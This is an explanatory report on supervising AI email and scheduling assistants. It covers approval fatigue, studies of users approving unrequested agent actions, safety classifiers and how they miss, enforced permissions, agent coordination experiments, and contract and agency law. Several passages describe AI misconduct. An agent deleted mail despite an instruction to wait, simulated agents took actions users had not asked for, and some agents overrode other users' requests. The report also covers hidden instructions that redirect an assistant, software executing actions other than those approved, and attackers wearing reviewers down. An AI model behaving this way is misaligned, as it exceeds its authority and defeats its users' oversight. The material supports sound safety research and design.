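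Smaller disclosures are probably more common, since assistants often explain more than they need to. If a supplier proposes three o'clock, the reply only has to say that the manager isn't free. An assistant with the full calendar might add that she has a hospital appointment. An assistant with access only to free and busy times can't make this mistake, but if the three o'clock entry is only a reminder to water the plants, it will turn down a time the manager could have accepted.

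## Does approving each action keep the user in control?

An approval step gives the user a veto over each action the assistant proposes, but people often fail to use it. In one experiment with a simulated day of email, travel and errands, participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the actions that went beyond their requests. Approval also doesn't help when the assistant never mentions an email, because the user has no proposal to reject.

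### What the products stop for

Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before it sent an email, bought something or deleted a calendar event. On email sites, a "watch mode" also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks outright, including bank transactions and stock trades, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025).

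Watch mode makes no sense for an assistant that sorts mail while its user sleeps. Newer products ask users to approve selected actions and also use automated checks.

A Dot needs the user's approval to make purchases and to sign in with saved passwords. Users set its other limits through Custom Rules, which OpenAI backs with a separate check before the Dot acts. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* gives the example of someone who may be happy for a Dot to find a cheaper internet deal but not to sign them up with a new provider.

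Claude Duet needs approval for steps including payments and deletions, according to Owen (2026) in *What Claude Duet means for your workday*. An AI model called the "auto mode classifier" also checks Duet's actions and blocks steps the user didn't ask for, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Anthropic's ordinary Claude assistant can have more freedom. In August it became able to send Gmail messages without asking permission, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reports, although users can still require approval.

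OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams in companies and universities build and share, have a stricter default than Dots. A person must approve any action that changes data in another service, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). But whoever builds the agent can change this default, so an employee may be using an agent whose approval settings a colleague chose. Administrators can switch off particular actions for everyone. They can also restrict the values an action accepts, which could keep an agent's emails within the company's own domain.

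OpenAI logs each workspace agent's runs, messages, requests to connected services, and memory reads and changes. Administrators can export these records as files that nobody can alter, usually within half an hour of the event. The logs help a company work out what went wrong, but they can't recall an email that has already gone out.

### What approval can prevent

The user often knows things the assistant can't see, such as a flight booked through a personal account, and approval is the last chance to use that knowledge. Approval can also expose an attack. If a hidden instruction leads a project manager's assistant to forward contracts to a stranger, she will see a request that has nothing to do with her work.

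OpenAI's tests of Operator included mistakes that a user could catch. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes in 100 tasks that resembled everyday use. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If both figures apply to the same mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown (0.90 ÷ 0.92), which is far better than people have done in experiments.

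### Forty requests a day

Suppose the manager's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day. If she spends 45 seconds on each request, enough to compare a short draft with the original email, approval takes 30 minutes a day, or two and a half hours a week. That is nearly twice the 1.3 hours a week that Copilot saved the workers who were offered it in Dillon and colleagues' trial. At five seconds per request, approval takes only 3 minutes 20 seconds a day.

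If 1% of the proposals are wrong, she will see two mistakes among the 200 proposals in a five-day week. Reading carefully takes her an extra 2 hours 13 minutes a week. Even if she catches both mistakes by reading carefully and would catch neither by reading quickly, careful reading saves time only if the average mistake takes more than 67 minutes to fix. A wrong reply to a client might take that long to fix, but a mislabelled newsletter won't.

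The other 198 requests are fine, so she gets used to clicking "accept". *Approval fatigue* means that people stop reading requests closely because they get so many, and it is closely related to automation complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while also pursuing their own goals. The manager is trying to prepare for a budget review, and each request interrupts that work.

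The companies that sell agents know about the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Google DeepMind has warned that attackers might wear reviewers down on purpose, or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

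### What people let through

The largest measurements come from coding. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove they are careless, because if only 1% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Someone has to plant bad requests to find out whether users read what they approve.

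In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the command in an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one partway through each coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The manager would reach her fiftieth request on the second day, though her requests would be more spread out than the testers' were.

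The automated classifier that Duet also uses blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this comparison to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The classifier also did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in which the coding agent had gone further than its user wanted.

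In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Email instructions are at least as vague as coding ones. If the manager writes "sort out Thursday", a classifier might take that as permission to cancel a client meeting.

In Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for an attacker to mislead the classifier. But if Duet's version works the same way, it can't check whether a reply gives the supplier's deadline correctly, because it never receives the supplier's email.

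Approval requests can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. An email assistant that asks "Archive 214 conversations?" without listing them has the same problem. In 80 of the reports, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users choose because a session can otherwise produce hundreds of requests.

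### An experiment with everyday tasks

The best evidence on everyday tasks comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent as it handled an inbox and calendar, a trip to the airport, and some tasks after the trip. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary. The other seven went beyond the request, and included reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

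People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the seven actions they hadn't asked for. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 approval requests, or about eight seconds each. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of them approved and many travellers would be glad of. They still approved 32% of the other six.

Another group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each approval request but approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. Nobody in the study faced more than 18 approval requests, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may have judged an action by whether it seemed useful and forgotten to consider whether they had asked for it.

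The remaining participants set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, with 60% of the unrequested actions going ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until an action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

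Yan can't say why these participants approved more. About half of them joined after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without the late joiners. Participants also had no money or privacy of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor indicator of how many unwanted actions get through.

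### Checking the plan as well as the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can correct an agent's plan before it acts. The 248 participants used a language-model agent for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

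The agent first wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Those who checked actions could approve each one, give feedback and have the agent try again, or choose a different action themselves.

Involvement at either stage could improve the results, because people repaired faulty plans and corrected wrong actions. But it didn't make them better at knowing when to trust the agent, which He and colleagues measured by whether people trusted correct results and distrusted wrong ones. The researchers suspect that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible.

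User involvement also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, it made the plan worse. Three of the six tasks started with a correct plan, which edits could damage but not improve. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2025. A current model should write better plans, so users would have fewer faults to fix and their edits would more often risk damaging a good plan.

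People may still read a plan more carefully than a request to perform one action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind, so the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. An email assistant could also present the morning's work as one plan, such as "move the budget review, chase two invoices, decline the conference". The manager would read one list instead of several requests, but she could approve "chase two invoices" without knowing what the emails say.

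A plan can also reveal a problem that no single request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose the manager lets the assistant share a project folder with a client on Monday. On Thursday she lets it move the salary budget into that folder. Each request looks harmless, but together they let the client see what everyone earns.

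### Instructions and enforced permissions

The manager may want to approve every email sent outside her company. She can write this as an instruction, and the model will usually follow it, but it can misread or lose the instruction. For example, Summer Yue's agent deleted mail despite an instruction to wait.

The harness can enforce the same rule with ordinary software that compares the recipient's address with the company's domain each time the model tries to send a message, and holds the message if they don't match. Even if the model misunderstands the rule, it can't bypass this check, because it can reach the mail service only through the harness. Read-only access is the simplest enforced permission.

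Operator used both methods. The model decided when to ask for confirmation, and failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have. Watch mode paused the agent automatically when the user left the page.

Ordinary software can enforce only what it can check, such as a recipient, an amount, the time of day or the number of messages. A rule such as "don't promise delivery dates" requires a language model to interpret each draft, and the model may get it wrong. Yan also tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, so that a rule against deletion, for example, would cover every tool that deletes things. In a simulation where users had banned a category, 14% of the tools in that category got through.

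Organisations can also restrict what an assistant reads. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a setting that stops Claude from reading files and emails with confidentiality labels the organisation has blocked. Anthropic offers the setting only on a "best-effort basis", and it can't protect confidential emails that nobody has labelled.

The assistant also needs to do exactly what the user approved. Research on "approval laundering", cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, shows that software can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. An email assistant should therefore send exactly the text the manager saw, to the address she saw, and ask again before sending if either changes.

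### Alternatives to approving everything

Microsoft's proposal to seek approval only for high-impact or uncertain actions would save the manager a lot of time. If eight of her 40 daily requests are for actions that are hard to undo, she can spend 45 seconds on each and finish in six minutes. The other 32 actions would go ahead without her approval, and at an error rate of 1%, they would include between one and two mistakes a week.

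The main alternatives all leave some errors uncaught:

| Arrangement | What the user has to do | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only access | Read and send every message | Wrong details in a draft the user skims |
| Approval for irreversible actions only | Judge a few requests carefully | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices |
| Delayed sending | Look at outgoing mail before the delay ends | Anything sent while the user is away |
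| Undo | Notice the mistake and reverse it | Promises and secrets that others have already read |
| Limits by recipient or amount | Keep the limits up to date | A wrong message to an approved person, or a small unwanted purchase |
| Periodic sampling | Read a random selection afterwards | Most rare mistakes, and harm done before the check |

Whether an action can be undone depends on how many items it affects as well as on its type. Removing a label from one email is easy to undo. But two of Operator's five more serious mistakes were bulk removals of email labels, which can erase years of filing if the software keeps no record of which emails had them. An assistant could relabel a handful of messages without asking but stop for approval before changing hundreds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user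 could recover from the action.

Delayed sending protects users only if they check in time. A ten-minute delay doesn't help someone who is asleep, so an assistant working overnight should hold its messages until the user is awake. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, then a chance to undo the action. The study didn't test either feature.

A spending limit caps the loss from each unwanted purchase, but a purchase under the limit may still be one the user didn't want. In Yan's experiment, the agent tried to buy travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25 without being asked. A limit of $30 per purchase would have let both through. The software also needs a limit on total spending, or many small purchases could add up to a large sum.

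Approving recipients individually can reduce the number of requests without letting the assistant message anyone. Yan proposes that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the assistant could suggest a rule that lets it message that person without asking, while it continues to ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, so the assistant wouldn't be inferring permission from past behaviour, which Tang and colleagues rule out. The rule would still allow a badly worded message to that person, or one that reveals something the person shouldn't know.

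### Messages the user never sees

If the assistant leaves the supplier's order form off the morning brief, the manager has nothing to approve, delay or undo. Limiting the assistant to drafts doesn't prevent this, because it can still leave an email out of the brief. Owen reports that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can misjudge what is urgent.

Logs are of limited use here too. OpenAI's list of logged events for workspace agents includes requests to a connected service such as a mailbox, but not decisions to leave a message out of a summary. An administrator might see that the agent had retrieved the supplier's email, but would first need a reason to look for it.

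Periodic sampling can find these omissions if the sample includes mail the assistant set aside as well as actions it took. The manager can also prevent some of them with an enforced rule. An ordinary mail filter, running outside the language model, could show her every message from her boss, her main clients and her suppliers, however the assistant ranks it. She would then see more routine mail. The filter also couldn't recognise an important message from a new sender, so she would still need to look through some of the mail from strangers.

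## How are other people affected, and who answers for mistakes?

An assistant that saves its user time can take up other people's time, because they have to read what it sends. If it agrees to something by mistake, the user or the user's employer will probably be held responsible. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so most of the relevant law consists of older rules about contracts, employees and machines.

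### What recipients think of the sender

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or their supervisor. AI had either made light edits or written most of the email from a short prompt.

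When AI had only edited a supervisor's email, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was its author. When AI had written most of it and participants couldn't see the prompt, 25% agreed. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?* reports that 83% thought supervisors who used little AI were sincere, compared with 40% to 52% for those who used a lot.

Participants didn't find the heavily assisted emails less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI to help write them. But some called it lazy or dishonest, and others expected a manager to be able to write a simple email without help. Participants judged their own use of AI more kindly than their supervisor's.

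A congratulatory email is a hard case for AI, because it matters mainly as a sign that somebody took the trouble to write it. Participants thought AI was more acceptable for factual updates and routine reminders, which make up much of what an email assistant writes. In the scenarios, participants also knew how much AI the sender had used, which real recipients often don't know.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Coman and Cardon's earlier study of 887 working adults, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, found that participants generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably, whether or not they knew that AI had written them. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear "AI penalty" among 547 people, even when AI had only helped a human writer. A manager can expect some people to mind her using AI, but she can't tell from these studies which of her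 correspondents will.

### Work that somebody else has to finish

*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it. The term comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

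BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* found that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers had received workslop in the past month. Each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of those surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop (186 × 12 × 4,000 ≈ $8.9 million). The average across all employees is about $74 a month.

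These figures rest on recipients' memories and their guesses about what AI had produced. They cover slides, reports and code as well as email. The survey can't show how much AI-assisted work is bad, or whether bad work was less common before people had AI. BetterUp also sells a service that it presents as a solution to the problem. *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, from BetterUp, gives a different sample size, 1,004.

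The shift of effort from writer to reader is easy to calculate for a single email. If the writer saves s minutes and each of n readers spends r extra minutes, the group loses time when:

n × r > s

Suppose an assistant saves the project manager five minutes on a project update, but the update is longer and takes each of 12 colleagues an extra 30 seconds to read. Together, her colleagues lose six minutes, one more than she saves. If the assistant instead makes the update clearer and quicker to read, everyone saves time.

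Assistants can also increase the number of emails by making it quicker to write messages that people used to skip because they weren't worth ten minutes of writing. If 20 colleagues each send the manager one more email a week and each email takes a minute to read, she loses 20 minutes, more than the 15 minutes a week her own assistant saved her in the earlier time budget. Her assistant could summarise the extra mail, but then one model has expanded a short point into three paragraphs and another has shortened it again, and either could leave out a detail such as a deadline.

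### Should senders disclose the assistant?

The main argument for disclosure is that people draw conclusions from how a message reads. A careful apology suggests the sender has thought about what went wrong, and a firm delivery date suggests somebody has checked it. A recipient who knows that an assistant sent the message unsupervised can confirm the date before relying on it. Recipients may also want to know that software will read their reply, especially before writing something confidential.

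Disclosure puts honest senders at a disadvantage, though. Cardon and Coman's results suggest that a manager who admits to heavy use of AI will seem less sincere than one who hides it. The label "written with AI" is also vague, because it could describe an email in which AI corrected a comma or one that no human has seen. If nearly every message carries the same footer, people will stop reading it. Someone who uses AI to write in a second language may also have thought about the message as carefully as anyone else.

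Most of these objections are to labelling AI help with writing. They are much weaker against a notice that an assistant sent a message without human review, because recipients can act on that information. If an assistant had its own email address, as OpenAI plans for Dots, recipients could see its involvement without a footer. Disclosure matters less when the user has read and approved the message, unless the recipient would reasonably expect personal effort, as with condolences or praise.

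### When assistants deal with each other

Some recipients will have assistants too. Suppose four people each want a meeting with the same director, who has four free slots on Thursday. Their assistants all prefer the earliest slot, so all four ask for 9:00. One gets it, the other three ask for 10:00, and so on. Filling the four slots this way takes ten requests (4 + 3 + 2 + 1). A single assistant acting for everyone could do it with four, and could also ask who has the most urgent business.

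*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of competition in four simulated settings, using 77 scenarios and up to five AI models. It compared a *coordinator*, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
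|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for adding code to a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| A group food order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as the team | – |

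The group orders and bookings are the closest to an email assistant's work. In each, one user made a request that affected the others, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more so that others could pay less. Across four models, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases. But that agent often acted before its messages arrived, so it had received the request by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

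Agents also overrode each other. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. According to an AI judge, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the runs with Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones, and they couldn't establish that either behaviour caused the worse results.

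When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed, Opus 5 honoured the request 45.5% of the time without any change, and 73.1% of the time when software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made little difference.

More conversation between agents didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other but could still see shared notes. Their usual mistake was to book an urgent patient on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. With firmer instructions about same-day booking and acting on what they learned, separate agents succeeded in 95.3% of cases and overtook the coordinator. A clinic can require every agent that uses its calendar to follow such instructions, but nobody can give them to all the assistants in an ordinary email thread.

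Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make users' wishes conflict, so the results don't show how often assistants clash in ordinary use. A coordinator also needs everyone's requests in one place. A company could run one for its own staff, but two companies negotiating a contract would have good reason not to share one.

Assistants that run on the same model may clash more often because they can make the same choice for the same reason. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had the same information about shared capacity. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs. That average rose to 7.25 when each agent's instructions also contained a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Different numbers give otherwise identical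 agents a basis for choosing differently, but agents running on Haiku made the same choice whatever number they had.

### One email that accepts a contract term

Suppose a project manager lets her AI assistant answer scheduling emails by itself. A supplier writes to her, "We can keep the delivery date if you commit to 500 units a quarter. Does that work, and are you still free on Friday at ten?" The assistant checks Friday's calendar and replies, "Yes, that works for us." The supplier buys materials for 500 units a quarter, and the manager finds out about the commitment when the first invoice arrives.

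*Agency law* covers people who act for others. A *principal* (here, the manager's company) lets an *agent* (the manager) deal with outsiders on its behalf. This legal meaning of "agent" differs from the software one.

The manager has *actual authority* to do what the company has told her, or reasonably led her to believe, she may do. If the company limits her to orders of 100 units, she has no actual authority to commit to 500.

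The company may still have to honour the order because of *apparent authority*. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that this can arise when an outsider reasonably believes that an agent may act for the principal. The belief has to come from something the principal said or did. If the company has paid for everything the manager ordered by email over five years, the supplier has good reason to think she can place orders. A limit the supplier has never heard of may not protect the company.

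The assistant is unlikely to count as an agent in this legal sense. US agency law generally requires an agent to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court, and predicts that courts won't treat them as legal persons. The supplier's claim therefore depends on whether the assistant's email counts as the manager's and, if so, whether an email from the manager commits the company.

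A court might still apply apparent authority by analogy. The supplier has no reason to doubt that the manager agreed when the assistant writes from her address with her signature, but might have reason to ask her first if the reply comes from an address that plainly belongs to software. How much difference this would make is unsettled.

### What US law provides for automated contracts

The most relevant US law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. UETA applies when both sides have agreed to do business electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their behavior.

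The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. The drafters' official comments call such software a tool and treat its actions as those of the person who uses it. Under the Act, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, and two electronic agents can form one with each other even if no human knew the terms.

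The manager's company therefore can't escape the order just because nobody read the reply, but it can dispute what the reply meant. UETA leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary contract law, and "Yes, that works for us" could refer to the call, the 500 units or both. The company's best argument may be that the supplier should have noticed the ambiguity and asked.

UETA also has rules about errors, but they give the user of an assistant little help:

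| Error | Result under UETA |
|---|---|
| The two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and one side skipped it | The side that followed the procedure can cancel if the procedure would have caught the error |
| A person makes a mistake while ordering from another party's automated system, which offers no chance to correct it | The person can cancel if they report it promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and haven't benefited from it |
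| A person's own assistant makes the mistake | No special right to cancel; the contract and the general law of mistake apply |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the right to cancel more broadly, and suggests that people may be able to cancel purchases their own agents made if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The drafters' comments contradict this. They limit the right to errors people make when dealing with the other side's software, and leave an electronic agent's errors to the other rules.

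Under the general law of mistake, the company would have a better case if the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong, for example because the manager had never ordered more than 50 units, and a weaker case if 500 was a normal order. In practice, a correction is also much easier for the supplier to accept before it has bought the materials. A sending delay can prevent the dispute because, under UETA, an email is sent only after it leaves the sender's control.

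The drafters had in mind programs that followed preset instructions, though they expected that courts might one day have to deal with software that learned. They said the intention behind an automated contract comes from the "programing and use" of the machine. Proskauer notes that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing. The provider of a commercial assistant does most of the programming, and its interests may differ from the user's.

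New York's own statute doesn't mention electronic agents. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts made through them, but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA has no force outside the United States. Some of its rules come from a United Nations model law, so other countries may have similar ones, but a dispute with a British or German supplier could be decided under different law.

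### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a narrow decision, is a popular example of a company having to answer for its AI. Jake Moffatt booked a flight to a grandmother's funeral, relying on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

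The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on that information and lost money. The tribunal also rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development because earlier cases had dealt with preprogrammed tools.

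The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It didn't decide whether an AI assistant can accept a contract term, or whether the company that built a chatbot shares the blame. Moffatt was also a consumer relying on a company's public website, while the supplier is a business that could have asked the manager what she meant. The decision still makes it harder for a company to argue that its software is responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies.

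### The user, the employer and the provider

A US appeals court has also treated an AI agent's actions as the user's. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

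The decision concerned computer-access laws and a preliminary order, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. ZwillGen reports that the court noted there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability to consumers as wide open.

If the manager had used the assistant for a private purchase, the seller would expect her to pay. Because she was working, the supplier will probably pursue her employer, which has more money and whose name is on the order. The employer might then discipline her if she had broken its rules. Its case would be weaker if it had supplied the assistant, set its permissions and never told staff which emails the assistant could answer. That could easily happen where Dots are switched on by default.

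The employer might try to recover its loss from the provider. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service. The terms for early AI devices that could act for their users generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and asked users to cover claims arising from its use. The Future of Privacy Forum says a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user, as unconscionable (grossly unfair).

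These terms can change, and a business contract may offer better ones than a consumer subscription. Proskauer notes that AI companies began protecting customers against some copyright claims in 2023 and might compete on terms for agents in the same way. A disclaimer in the provider's contract with the manager's company doesn't reduce what that company owes the supplier, who never agreed to it.

Another unsettled question is whether the provider must be loyal to the user. A human agent generally has to act in the principal's interests and avoid conflicts of interest, but software can't owe these duties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. Proskauer gives the example of an assistant that buys from the provider's preferred shop even when another offers better value. The user might never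 find out and might still have to pay for the purchase.

Data protection law in the European Union and Britain gives employers further duties. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller* of that data, and remains responsible when it hires a provider to process it. The organisation needs a lawful basis for the processing and a suitable contract with the provider. If the manager connects her work mailbox to an assistant she subscribes to privately, her employer may have no such contract, even though the mailbox contains information about clients and colleagues. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, but connecting an assistant to a work inbox is unlikely to qualify.

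### "My assistant did not flag it"

No study described here tests how people react to this excuse. Cardon and Coman's participants judged their own use of AI more leniently than their supervisor's, so a user may find the excuse more convincing than a client waiting for a reply would. The client also learns that the manager let software decide whether their email deserved her attention. Most people would probably forgive this once if she apologised and replied quickly. By the third time, she knows the assistant misses the client's emails, but she has done nothing about it.

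The excuse is weaker still in a contract dispute. Suppose the supplier's contract allows it to raise prices by email unless the manager objects within 30 days, and her assistant files the notice with the newsletters. Under UETA, an email generally counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve it from, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". The drafters compare this to someone never reading a notice that came by post. The 30 days would normally start when the email arrived, unless the contract set a different rule.

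But receiving an email doesn't mean agreeing to it. If the contract said nothing about price rises, the manager's silence would not normally count as acceptance, even if she had seen the notice.

In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether she had taken reasonable care. Relying on an assistant might be reasonable if she sampled the hidden mail and had a separate filter for important clients. It would be harder to defend if she never checked that mail, especially since Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency. The excuse helps most where the law depends on what someone actually knew. If the supplier accused her of deliberately ignoring the notice, a record showing that the assistant had filed it unread would support her account.
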